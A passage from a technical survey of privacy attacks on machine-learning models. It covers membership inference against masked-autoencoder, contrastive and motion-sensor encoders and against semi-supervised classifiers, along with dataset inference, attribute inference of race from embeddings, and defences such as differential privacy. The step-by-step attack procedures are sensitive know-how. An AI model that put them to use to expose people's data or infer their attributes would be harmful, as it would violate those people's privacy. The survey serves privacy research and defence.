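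The results on encoders that Sun and colleagues trained themselves do not have this problem, since members and non-members came from the same collection and every attack on version 1 stayed at chance. But they depend on the attacker having a sample of real members, which shows whether members' embeddings are longer or shorter than non-members'. Without that sample, the attacker would have to learn this from a shadow encoder, and could get it backwards if that encoder was trained differently from the target.

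## Membership inference when the encoder's training method differs or is unknown

EncoderMI can only work if the encoder was trained to produce similar embeddings for different views of the same image. Many image encoders are trained in other ways, and a company that sells access to an encoder may keep its training method secret. In these cases, an attacker needs either an attack designed for that encoder's training task or a sign of membership that appears regardless of the task.

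### Masked image modelling

In masked image modelling, an encoder learns through the task of predicting hidden parts of images. The standard version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), cuts each image into patches and hides 75% of them at random. The encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing patches from those vectors. The loss is the difference between the predicted and real pixels. Developers need only the encoder after training, so they may release it without the decoder.

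The loss in masked image modeling depends on which patches are hidden but not on the other images in the batch, so each image has its own loss, as with a classifier. An outsider can't compute this loss without the decoder, so Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, trained a substitute, called a shadow decoder.

1. Gather images that resemble the target's training data and split them in half. Train a shadow encoder and decoder on one half.
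2. Measure the shadow pair's reconstruction error on both halves, and choose the threshold that best separates them.
3. Attach the shadow decoder to the target encoder and train the decoder further on the shadow images, leaving the encoder unchanged.
4. Mask the image in question, reconstruct it, and answer "member" if the error is below the threshold.

Step 3 adapts the decoder to the target's coordinates, which avoids the mismatch that probably made raw-embedding attacks on contrastive encoders fail. The threshold may still be too strict, because the shadow decoder was trained on the shadow members but not on the target's members.

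The attacker needs similar data, the mask ratio and a full copy of the encoder. Li, He and colleagues consider access to a full copy realistic because customers get the best results by retraining the whole encoder for their own task. The table gives the attack's accuracy.

| Encoder | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 72.7% | 69.6% | 68.1% |
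| ViT-Large | 307 million | 82.0% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | 88.7% | 83.2% | 83.4% |

A version of EncoderMI that compared embeddings of ten random maskings of each image never exceeded 51.5%. However, a network trained on a shadow encoder's embeddings and internal values reached 82.6% against ViT-Huge on Tiny-ImageNet, almost as high as the new attack, so reconstruction was not the only way to infer membership.

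Longer training made the attack on ViT-Base more accurate, from 52.1% after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 to 72.7% after 500. Hiding more of each image also raised accuracy, from 52.3% with a tenth of the patches hidden to 76.4% with nine tenths, though the mask ratio made little difference on Tiny-ImageNet. Against ViT-Huge on CIFAR-10, using a ten-layer shadow decoder when the real one had eight layers cut accuracy from 88.7% to 75.9%, although Li, He and colleagues describe the loss from guessing the decoder's depth wrongly as minor.

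All of these encoders are very large relative to the small image datasets they were trained on, which makes memorisation more likely. The cost of training ruled out a test on ImageNet.

### PartCrop

PartCrop, first presented at a conference in 2024, does not require the attacker to know the training method. In *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) base the attack on the observation that several kinds of self-supervised encoder represent parts of objects well, such as a dog's muzzle or the seat of a chair. In their examples, the match between a part and the regions of its image peaked more sharply for training images than for new ones.

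The attack takes 128 random crops of an image, each covering 8% to 20% of its area, and obtains an embedding for each. For the whole image it obtains a feature map, a grid with a separate vector for each region. Multiplying a crop's embedding by every vector in the grid gives one score per region, and the attack rescales these scores into shares v that add up to 1. It then measures how far the shares are from an even spread u with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

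$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,v) = \sum_j u_j \log\frac{u_j}{v_j}$$

With four regions, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a divergence of 0.90 from an even spread, while shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.05. PartCrop repeats the measurement with a random pattern in place of the even spread. A small neural network then uses the resulting 256 numbers to classify the image as "member" or "non-member".

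Zhu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it needs the encoder's feature map, which a service that returned a single embedding per image would not supply. Their main test also gave the attacker half of the encoder's training images and half of the non-members to train the attack network. The first figure in each table cell is PartCrop's accuracy on the remaining images, and the second is EncoderMI's. DINO, like MoCo, learns by matching views of the same image.

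| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (small ViT) | 57.7% / 53.2% | 58.4% / 51.7% | 66.4% / 50.2% |
| DINO (small ViT) | 59.1% / 66.4% | 60.6% / 55.5% | 56.1% / 63.9% |
| MoCo (ResNet-18) | 78.8% / 60.8% | 77.2% / 57.3% | 73.8% / 62.3% |

PartCrop beat chance on every encoder, and it scored between 55.3% and 69.0% on five further training methods. But it was weak against everything except MoCo and the clustering-based method SwAV, and EncoderMI did better on two of the three DINO encoders. The EncoderMI result for MoCo on CIFAR-10 is also relevant to the dispute over that attack. EncoderMI scored 60.8% here, with 50,000 training images, while Liu and Qu obtained 91.4% with 10,000.

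In a harder test, the attacker had no images from the target's dataset. The attacker trained the attack on an encoder for one dataset and used it against an encoder for another. Against MoCo, the attack's accuracy was between 74% and 79% when the two datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Against MAE and DINO, it was at most 57.2%.

The most worrying result came from an attack with an average accuracy of only 62.9%. The attacker trained on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked a MoCo encoder for CIFAR-10, and the precision and recall imply that the attack flagged 25.9% of members and about 0.04% of non-members. Even LiRA caught a smaller share of a CIFAR-10 classifier's members, at a higher false-positive rate. When the two datasets were swapped, the same method flagged nearly all members but also 92% of non-members. An attacker with no known members to test on could not tell which of these outcomes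 they had.

### Larger datasets and larger encoders

Zhu and colleagues then attacked encoders trained on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet, which has more than a million images. As the training set grew, the attack became weaker on MAE, improved and then declined on DINO, and improved throughout on MoCo, where accuracy reached 66.0%. But on a MoCo encoder trained on about 13 million images, accuracy fell to 51.4%. Larger encoders were generally easier to attack, so increasing the data and increasing the model size tend to have opposite effects on the attack's accuracy.

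Some versions of PartCrop's neural network failed completely on ImageNet encoders. To fix this, PartCrop-v2 normalises the values inside the network and replaces an activation function that discarded negative numbers. Against MoCo, these changes raised the accuracy of two failing versions from 50.0% to 66.2%. The default network already did at least as well, so PartCrop-v2 makes the attack more dependable but no stronger. Against an MAE encoder, accuracy for a failing version rose only from 50.6% to 52.7%, which suggests that the high accuracies against masked encoders on small datasets may not carry over to ImageNet.

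### Motion-sensor data

*Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhao, Wang and Wang, describes an attack on human-movement encoders, which process the accelerometer and gyroscope readings that phones record. According to its abstract, an overfitted encoder produces "more distinct feature vectors" for altered copies of its training data than for altered copies of new data. This is apparently the opposite of the pattern EncoderMI relies on, in which altered copies of training data have more similar feature vectors.

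The attack first uses the frequencies in a reading to decide whether the person was moving. If so, it makes 100 copies, in each of which a single constant reading replaces 20 of the 120 time steps. If not, it multiplies the accelerometer values by a random factor between 10 and 40. It then measures the distance d from the original's embedding to each copy's, and uses the standard deviation of these distances as the score:

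$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i - \bar{d}\right)^2}$$

The attack treats a high score as evidence of membership. The score measures how uneven the distances are, not how large they are. For example, if one sample's copies lie at distances of 1, 1, 5 and 5 from the original, the distances average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If another sample's four copies all lie at a distance of 4, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 0. The attack would favour the first sample as the member, even though its copies are closer to the original on average.

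The two findings are compatible because the attacks alter inputs differently. EncoderMI alters them in ways the encoder learned to ignore in training. Zhao and colleagues trained their contrastive encoder with added noise and resampling, then attacked it with flattening and scaling, which it had not learned to ignore. Their explanation is that an overfitted encoder still recognises some altered copies of a training record but not others, so its responses vary more.

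The attack was weak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified between 0.6% and 8.6% of members across three datasets and two kinds of encoder, where guessing would identify 1%. A version for attackers who have data from the training distribution identified between 2.1% and 9.9%.

Even these figures may overstate the leak, because the non-members were different people from the members. In the largest dataset, the members came from seven users and the non-members from two others. A classifier built on the contrastive encoder had a loss of 0.044 on the training data, 0.052 on unseen data from the same distribution and 0.713 on the two new users. Most of the gap in loss between members and non-members came from this distribution shift. The attack may be detecting unfamiliar ways of moving, or unfamiliar phones, as much as whether the data was used in training.

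### Dataset inference

Membership evidence that is too weak to settle whether one record was in the training data can be decisive when combined across thousands of records. Dataset inference combines evidence this way to test whether a model derives from a particular private dataset. A company could use it to show that a rival had copied its encoder by querying it and training a model on the outputs.

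Dataset inference for classifiers measures how far records lie from the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. Encoders don't predict classes, so they have no such boundaries. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the distances with a density model, which estimates how typical an embedding is.

An arbitrator, such as a court's expert, splits the owner's private training images into two parts and embeds both with the suspect encoder. The arbitrator then fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the embeddings of one part. If the suspect encoder derives from the private data, embeddings of the other part should fit this mixture better than embeddings of fresh images do. The arbitrator compares the average fit of these two sets with a t-test and treats a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of theft.

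For example, suppose the members' scores are higher by only 0.05 standard deviations on average. The best threshold would classify a single record correctly 51% of the time. With 25,000 records in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/25,000), or about 0.009, so the difference is 5.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large about once in a hundred million tests. (Researchers pool documents in a similar way to test language models.)

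The arbitrator needs the private training data, fresh images from the same distribution and access to all the encoders, whereas the thief needs only images and the ability to query the owner's encoder with them. Dziedzic and colleagues had to merge and re-split one of their datasets, SVHN, because its official training and test images came from different distributions, which would have invalidated the test.

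| Encoder under test | p-value, owner trained on CIFAR-10 | p-value, owner trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Stolen copies | 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent encoders | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.54 |

The method separated every stolen copy in this table from the independent encoders, even when the thief shuffled the numbers in each embedding. It was less consistent when the thief made fewer queries. For one ImageNet encoder, a copy made with 10,000 queries gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰, while a copy made with 30,000 gave an inconclusive 0.09. The independent encoders had all trained on clearly different datasets. It would be harder to distinguish a stolen copy from a rival's encoder trained on similar images that the rival had collected honestly.

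### Defences that reduce overfitting

Zhu and colleagues tried stopping training early, which gives an encoder less time to memorise. They also raised the smallest crop used in training from 20% to 50% of the image, so that the encoder saw fewer isolated parts. The table shows both defences on CIFAR-100, along with differentially private training. The first figure is PartCrop's accuracy and the second is the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the encoder.

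| Defence | MAE | DINO | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% / 48.3% | 58.1% / 57.1% | 77.2% / 44.0% |
| Early stopping | 56.9% / 45.1% | 57.0% / 49.8% | 74.6% / 41.4% |
| Narrower crops | 54.3% / 46.8% | 55.1% / 50.9% | 71.3% / 35.4% |
| Differential privacy | 54.5% / 13.2% | 54.4% / 11.7% | 50.0% / 23.1% |

Narrower crops were a good trade-off for MAE, but they reduced MoCo's usefulness by almost nine points and still left the attack at 71.3%. Blending pairs of training images protected MoCo far better, cutting the attack to 56.9%. Zhu and colleagues tested blending as a difficulty the attacker might face and left it out of their comparison of defences, so its effect on usefulness is unclear.

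Early stopping did not consistently protect the motion-sensor encoders of Zhao and colleagues. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the accuracy of the attack on masked encoders by 8 to 13 points on CIFAR-10.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits every possible attack at once. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible models,

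$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

If a model is trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an attack's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 10, a common choice in experiments, e^ε is about 22,000, so the bound gives no useful limit at that false-positive rate.

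Clipping each record's gradient to length C does not limit that record's influence to C under a contrastive loss, because the loss links the records in a batch. Zhu and colleagues took their settings from a tutorial on image classifiers. Those settings alone would not establish a formal privacy guarantee for MoCo, even though the attack failed.

In *Differentially private optimization for non-decomposable objective functions*, Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023) proposed Logit-DP, which clips the gradient of each pairwise similarity instead. Cosine similarities are bounded, so adding a record to a batch of B gives it a weight of roughly 1/B in each of the B other loss terms. Its total influence therefore stays bounded as the batch grows. DP-CLIP clips the gradient of the whole batch to length at most C, so the gradients of any two batches differ by at most 2C after clipping. But this also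 caps the useful signal at C, however many images the batch contains.

Li, Gong and colleagues divide the batch into random groups, compare images only within their group, and clip each group's gradient separately. One record can then affect only one group's gradient, while the gradients from all groups are still summed. The table applies these bounds to a batch of 2,048 images in 128 groups. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 embeddings, with ε = 10.

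| What training clips | Most that one record can change the sum | Largest possible sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each record's gradient | 4,097C | 2,048C | 33.6% |
| The whole batch's gradient | 2C | C | 35.1% |
| Each group's gradient | 2C | 128C | 42.3% |

In the first two rows, the largest possible signal is about half of what one record could change. With groups, it is 64 times as large, but each image is compared with fewer others. Groups of about 4 to 16 images worked best.

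An untrained encoder scored 30.6% on the same test and one trained without privacy protection scored 60.3%, so the best private method kept only about two fifths of the benefit of training. Logit-DP scored 32.1% and took 60 hours to train, while the group method took one hour. Kong and colleagues had reported results close to non-private training in their experiments on CIFAR-10.

Li, Gong and colleagues also attacked encoders trained on image-text pairs, using the loss and full access to the parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 10.4% and 65.2% of members when the encoders were trained without differential privacy, and at most 2.6% when they were trained with it at ε = 10. The protection against this attack was much better than ε = 10 guarantees. But the guarantee covers a single training pair, so someone who contributed many photographs has weaker protection.

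Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a different training task. Li, Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that trained an image encoder privately with the masked-autoencoder loss. That loss is computed separately for each image, so the usual per-record gradient clipping applies unchanged.

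## Membership inference on semi-supervised classifiers

A semi-supervised classifier returns class probabilities, so an attacker can run the standard attacks on it unchanged. But most of the training images had only pseudo-labels, which can be wrong, so an attacker who knows what an image shows may not know which label the model was trained to give it.

### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined two older ideas: training a model on its own confident predictions, and training it to give the same answer for different views of an image.

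1. Take 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Make a weak view of each labelled image, by shifting it slightly and flipping it half the time, and compute the cross-entropy loss against the real label.
3. Make a weak view of each unlabelled image and obtain the model's class probabilities for it. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing in this step.
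4. Make a strong view of each image that received a pseudo-label, with heavy random distortions and a patch cut out, and compute the loss against the pseudo-label.
5. Adjust the model to lower the sum of the labelled and unlabelled losses.

For an unlabelled image u with likeliest class ŷ, the loss is

$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} -\log p(\hat{y} \mid u_{\text{strong}}) & \text{if } p(\hat{y} \mid u_{\text{weak}}) \ge 0.95 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

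If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the weak view and 0.60 for the strong one, the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51, and training raises the 0.60. This happens even if the picture shows a dog, because the loss doesn't use the true label.

The loss depends only on the image and the model, so each image has its own loss, unlike in contrastive learning. With 250 labelled images, FixMatch classified 94.9% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly.

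### FlexMatch and UDA

A fixed threshold excludes most images from classes that the model finds difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore gave each class its own threshold. Their method counts how many unlabelled images the model assigns to each class with a confidence above 0.95, and divides by the count for the most successful class. If the resulting fraction for class c is β, the threshold for that class is

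$$T(c) = 0.95 \cdot \frac{\beta}{2 - \beta}$$

If 4,000 images pass for "ship" and 2,000 for "cat", β for "cat" is 0.5 and its threshold falls to 0.32. More of the difficult images then enter training, and presumably more pseudo-labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch still cut the error rate on new images from 46.4% to 39.9%.

UDA, an older method, comes from *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019). It uses a threshold of 0.8 on small images, and its target is the full set of class probabilities rather than a single class. UDA sharpens these probabilities by raising each to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.994, 0.005 and 0.001. It therefore also trains the model towards near-certainty on its unlabelled images, whether or not the model's guesses are right.

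### Where the standard attacks split

In *Semi-Leak*, He, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked models they had trained with all three methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They split each dataset into four equal parts, to serve as members and non-members for the target model and for one shadow model. For CIFAR-10, each part held 15,000 images. Between 500 and 4,000 of the target's members kept their labels, and the rest were used without labels. The attacker had black-box access to the target and data from the same distribution as its training data, and in the main tests also knew its architecture.

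The standard attacks fall into two groups. Some use the true label, for example by labelling a record a member if the model gives its true class a high probability. Others use only the shape of the output, such as its entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. "Modified entropy" also takes the true label into account. The table gives the AUC of four attacks against FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels.

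| What the attack examines | Uses the true label | Labelled members | Unlabelled members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | Yes | 0.955 | 0.370 |
| Modified entropy | Yes | 0.955 | 0.341 |
| Entropy | No | 0.941 | 0.894 |
| All probabilities, sorted, through an attack network | No | 0.944 | 0.899 |

All four attacks work well on labelled members, but the two that use the true label do worse than random guessing on unlabelled members. Only about one member in thirty had a label, so the first attack's AUC over all members would be about 0.39.

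He and colleagues attribute the failure to the model being right about as often on unlabelled members as on non-members. That would explain an AUC near 0.5, but not one of 0.370, which means that unlabelled members usually score lower than non-members. A likely reason is that training made the model confident in wrong pseudo-labels, but this is an inference from the numbers, not a result that He and colleagues report.

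Suppose a model mistakes two pictures of dogs for cats. The first was an unlabelled training example with the pseudo-label "cat", and the model gives it a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The second was not in the training set, and its probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. An attack that uses the probability of the true class wrongly ranks the second picture as the more likely member, because 0.40 is higher than 0.02. An attack that uses entropy ranks them correctly, because the member has the lower entropy (0.10, compared with 0.67).

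In the extreme case, the model would be nearly certain about every unlabelled member and much less certain about every non-member. Members it classified correctly would then score above all non-members, and misclassified members would score below all non-members, so the AUC would equal the share of members classified correctly. A FixMatch model with the same number of CIFAR-100 labels classified only 27.6% of new images correctly, so this account predicts an AUC well below 0.5. It also predicts an AUC above 0.5 when most pseudo-labels are right. On CIFAR-10, where FixMatch with 500 labels classified 86.6% of new images correctly, the true-class attack on FlexMatch had an AUC of 0.643 over all members.

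### Comparing weak and strong views

He and colleagues then designed an attack that compares the model's class probabilities for different views of one image. Like EncoderMI, which targets contrastive encoders, it is based on the views used in training.

1. Make K weak and K strong views of the image, and query the model with all of them.
2. Measure the distance between the outputs for every pair of weak views, every pair of strong views, and every weak view with every strong one. This gives three matrices of K × K numbers.
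3. Flatten each matrix into a list, sort it from largest to smallest, and join the three lists into one of 3K² numbers.
4. Give the list to a small neural network, which the attacker has trained on the shadow model's members and non-members.

With K = 10, the network receives 300 numbers. Only 190 of them carry separate information, because the weak–weak and strong–strong matrices contain each pair twice and compare each view with itself.

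The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two sets of probabilities p and q lie from their average m:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Suppose the classifier assigns one view of an image probabilities of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". If it assigns another view 0.90 and 0.10, the distance between the two predictions is 0.12. If it instead assigns the second view 0.60 and 0.40, the distance is 0.36. The attack does not check whether "cat" is correct, so a wrong pseudo-label does not cause it to fail.

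Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, the attack had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.722 for the best standard attack. Using 100 views of each kind raised the AUC to 0.806. The advantage depended on the choice of distance, since cosine distance gave an AUC of 0.679, lower than that of the standard attack.

Agreement between views is also hard to separate from confidence, since two outputs that both give "cat" a probability near 1 must be close together. The attack does not seem to depend on reproducing the comparison between weak and strong views used in training. In one test on CIFAR-100, an attacker who used only crops and flips for both kinds of view had an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.880 for one who used the target's own distortions.

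The attack also worked when the shadow model's architecture or width differed from the target's, and its AUC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 0.835 and 0.875.

### Leakage without an accuracy gap

He and colleagues tracked the attack during training and compared it with overfitting, which they defined as accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. This gap stayed near zero throughout, while the attack's AUC kept rising. The simplest standard attack, which labels an image a member if the model classifies it correctly, had an AUC of 0.497 against FlexMatch on CIFAR-10. The difference between the entropies of members and non-members did grow along with the tracked attack's AUC.

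They concluded that the leak does not come from overfitting. This is true under their definition, which compares the model's accuracy on members and on new images using the true labels. That definition suits semi-supervised training poorly, because the model never saw the true labels of 29 in 30 members. If the pseudo-labels were wrong as often as the model's predictions on new images, the model could reproduce every pseudo-label and still show no gap in accuracy. Measuring its loss against its own pseudo-labels would be a fairer test, and the entropy results suggest that this loss is lower for members.

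Averaging accuracy over the whole training set also obscures how differently the model treats labelled members. Suppose the CIFAR-100 model correctly classifies all 500 labelled images and 27.6% of all other images, whether unlabelled members or new. Its accuracy is then 72 points higher on labelled members than on new images, but only 2.4 points higher on the training set as a whole.

Accuracy gaps can mislead for ordinary classifiers too. In tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, a CIFAR-10 model with a loss ratio of 71 had an accuracy gap of 6.3 points, while a CIFAR-100 model with a loss ratio of 1.8 had a gap of 9.2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the first model's members and 2.4% of the second's. The model with the higher loss ratio was therefore more vulnerable, despite its smaller accuracy gap.

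That ratio would not work for a semi-supervised model if the developer computed it from true labels. Where the model is confident in wrong pseudo-labels, the unlabelled images it was trained on can have a higher loss than new images, and the developer would see no sign of a leak. The developer could instead compare the entropy of the model's predictions on training images and on new ones, which needs no labels.

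### Model width and the amount of unlabelled data

For a FixMatch model on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels, He and colleagues varied the network width (default 2) and the number of unlabelled images per labelled image in each training step (default 7). This ratio is not the same as the unlabelled share of the dataset.

| Width | Unlabelled images per labelled image | Accuracy on new images | AUC, all members | AUC, labelled | AUC, unlabelled |
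|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 21.7% | 0.726 | 0.954 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 7 | 27.6% | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 7 | 30.5% | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.0% | 0.578 | 0.965 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 16 | 24.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Nearly all the extra leakage from a wider network came from unlabelled members. Raising the ratio from 1 to 16 had an even larger effect, increasing the AUC from 0.578 to 0.909.

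Repetition probably explains part of the ratio's effect. Every run used 102,400 training steps, so the model processed each unlabelled image about 450 times at a ratio of 1 and about 7,000 times at a ratio of 16. It processed each labelled image about 13,000 times as a labelled example in every run, which may be why labelled members were easy to identify at every setting. The experiment cannot show whether a high ratio would still cause as much leakage if the model processed each unlabelled image equally often at every ratio.

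All of these models were poor classifiers, with at most 30.5% accuracy on new images. The effects may be larger or smaller in a model accurate enough to deploy.

### Defences

The attack became much stronger late in training, so He and colleagues tried stopping early. They used FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels.

| Defence | Accuracy on new images | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 0.918 |
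| Stopping after about 70% of training | 49.0% | 0.695 |
| Returning only the highest probability | 53.0% | 0.906 |
| Averaging four models | 54.9% | 0.905 |
| Differentially private training | 3.4% | 0.598 |

Hiding all but the highest probability barely helped, which again suggests that most of the evidence of membership is in the model's confidence. The last row is not a fair test of differential privacy because He and colleagues set the noise level to 0.00001, far too low for a meaningful guarantee, and the model still lost nearly all its accuracy.

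Some researchers have used pseudo-labels as a defence. *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (2023) describes a classifier for the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform. The method trains the classifier, adds pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes and trains it again, which narrows the gap between predictions on training and test nodes. This can protect the labelled nodes, because the model becomes confident about unlabelled ones as well. However, the unlabelled nodes now also count as members under the definition in *Semi-Leak*, and their own exposure may have increased.

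### When the attacker does not know the training method

Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Privacy Examination against Semi-Supervised Learning*, had a different user in mind: someone who suspects that a company collected their photographs without permission. This person knows that the model is semi-supervised, but not which method, architecture or data the company used. They train a shadow model on their own images with any semi-supervised method, make six altered copies of each image, and compute two numbers for each copy:

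$$-\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log p_{i,c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \max_c\, p_{i,c}$$

Here p_i is the model's output for copy i and p̄ is the average output over all six copies. The first number is low when the copies agree and the model is confident. The second is low when the model is confident about that copy, whichever class it predicts. A neural network classifies the image from these twelve numbers.

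Lou and colleagues trained target models with six semi-supervised methods, including FixMatch and UDA. Against FixMatch, their attack had an AUC between 0.863 and 0.901 on four datasets, while the best of five older attacks, a version of EncoderMI, reached about 0.70. They did not compare their attack with the one from *Semi-Leak*. Their AUC of 0.863 on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 0.780 that He and colleagues reported, but the two target models differed in architecture and training set size.

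The attack worked even when the shadow model and the target were trained with different methods. On STL-10, its accuracy against FixMatch was 91.9% when the shadow model also used FixMatch, and at least 84.5% when the shadow model used one of the other five methods. As in earlier tests on STL-10, some of this accuracy could be due to distribution shift, depending on where the non-members came from.

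The results also support the finding that the gap between training and test accuracy understates how much a model leaks about its training data. Lou and colleagues kept this gap below 8 percentage points, so the rule that labels an example a member if the model classifies it correctly would be right at most 54% of the time, but their own attack was right more than 80% of the time.

The two research groups disagree about which members are more exposed. Lou and colleagues say that unlabelled records are easier to identify, because the attack on a CIFAR-10 FixMatch model was 89.3% accurate with 250 labels and 86.1% accurate with 4,000. But labelled images made up only 12% of the training set for the 4,000-label model. If the change in their share explained the whole difference, and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the attack's detection rate would have to be nearly 60 percentage points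 lower for labelled members than for unlabelled ones.

Training time is a more plausible cause. Lou and colleagues adjusted the number of epochs so that models with different numbers of labels reached the same test accuracy, and a model with more labels normally needs fewer epochs to do so. *Semi-Leak* measured the attack separately on labelled and unlabelled members, and found that labelled members were usually more exposed. The difference nearly vanished at the default settings and reversed slightly in the widest network.

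### LiRA and semi-supervised training

Both papers report only average results. The precision and recall that Lou and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 13% of non-members. If 100 of 10,000 images were members, it would flag 89 of them and about 1,270 non-members, so only about one in fifteen flagged images would be a member.

Lou and colleagues left attacks at low false-positive rates to future work, and no LiRA test of a semi-supervised classifier appears to have been published since. The closest work is *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which studies distillation, where a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's predictions for unlabelled data. Pseudo-labelling is similar, except that the model trains on its own predictions. The paper adapted LiRA by running the whole process, teacher and student, for each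 shadow model. It found that distillation gave little protection to the student's training records, which correspond to the unlabelled members in semi-supervised learning.

The student also leaked membership in the teacher's training data, although it was not trained on those records. In one case, the attack queried a student on ten other images and determined with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Most of the ten did not show birds, but they had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. A labelled image in FixMatch might affect the pseudo-labels of other images in the same way. An attack that queries only the labelled image would miss that effect.

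In principle, LiRA should be more robust to wrong pseudo-labels than a simple threshold on the true-class score, because it works whether members' scores are higher or lower than non-members'. If training on a dog picture usually lowers the model's probability for "dog", a low score is evidence of membership. The offline version, which needs less compute, would lose this advantage because it counts only unusually high scores as evidence.

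Even the full version could have trouble with an image that gets the pseudo-label "cat" in some training runs and "dog" in others, because its scores as a member would form two clusters, which a single normal curve describes badly. Scoring the most likely class instead of the true one might avoid the problem, but nobody seems to have tested either version.

There also appears to be little or no published work on membership inference against semi-supervised language models, although the training methods also work on text. Xie and colleagues made altered copies of film reviews by translating them into French and back. Their classifier, trained on only 20 labelled reviews and a large unlabelled collection, had an error rate of 4.2% at telling positive reviews from negative ones. An attacker could query such a classifier with several paraphrases of a review and compare the outputs, as the image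 attacks do with views of an image. Jagielski and colleagues included small GPT-2 models in their distillation experiments, but those models learned to predict the next token from a teacher's probabilities and did not classify text.

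## Inferring hidden image content and sensitive attributes from embeddings

A class prediction discards most of what an image contains. A gender classifier, for example, reduces a face to two probabilities. An encoder returns hundreds or thousands of numbers that developers want to reuse for tasks they have not chosen yet, and attackers can reuse them too. In attribute inference, an attacker who has only an embedding deduces something about the original image. An attacker exploiting déjà vu memorisation has part of a training image and uses that part's embedding to infer what was in the rest.

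### Training a classifier on embeddings

Some services run the first layers of a model on the user's phone and send only the resulting vector to a server, so the photograph never leaves the phone. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) showed how someone who sees the vector can still learn about the photograph.

1. Collect images whose sensitive attribute is known, such as faces labelled by race.
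2. Query the encoder with these images, and train a small neural network to predict the attribute from the embedding.
3. Give the network the embedding of the hidden image.

The attacker needs black-box access and labelled images, but no shadow model. The attacker trains the network on embeddings from the target encoder itself, which avoids the mismatched coordinates that hamper membership attacks on raw embeddings.

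He and Zhang ran this attack on UTKFace, a set of more than 23,000 faces, using models trained to recognise gender. With a ResNet-18, the attack predicted race correctly 70.1% of the time from the contrastive model's embeddings and 42.2% of the time from the supervised model's, which they took from just before the classification layer. Always guessing the most common race would be correct 42.1% of the time, so the supervised model's embeddings gave the attack essentially no advantage. The two models recognised gender almost equally well (85.8% and 87.5%).

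The attacker's labelled set was a quarter of the collection, or about 6,000 faces. Across He and Zhang's datasets, an attacker with a tenth of the labelled data usually did better against a contrastive model than an attacker with all of it did against a supervised model.

He and Zhang's explanation is that contrastive embeddings describe images more fully. In their plot of the supervised model's embeddings, men and women formed two separate groups, with the races mixed within each. The contrastive model's embeddings separated the genders less cleanly but the races more cleanly.

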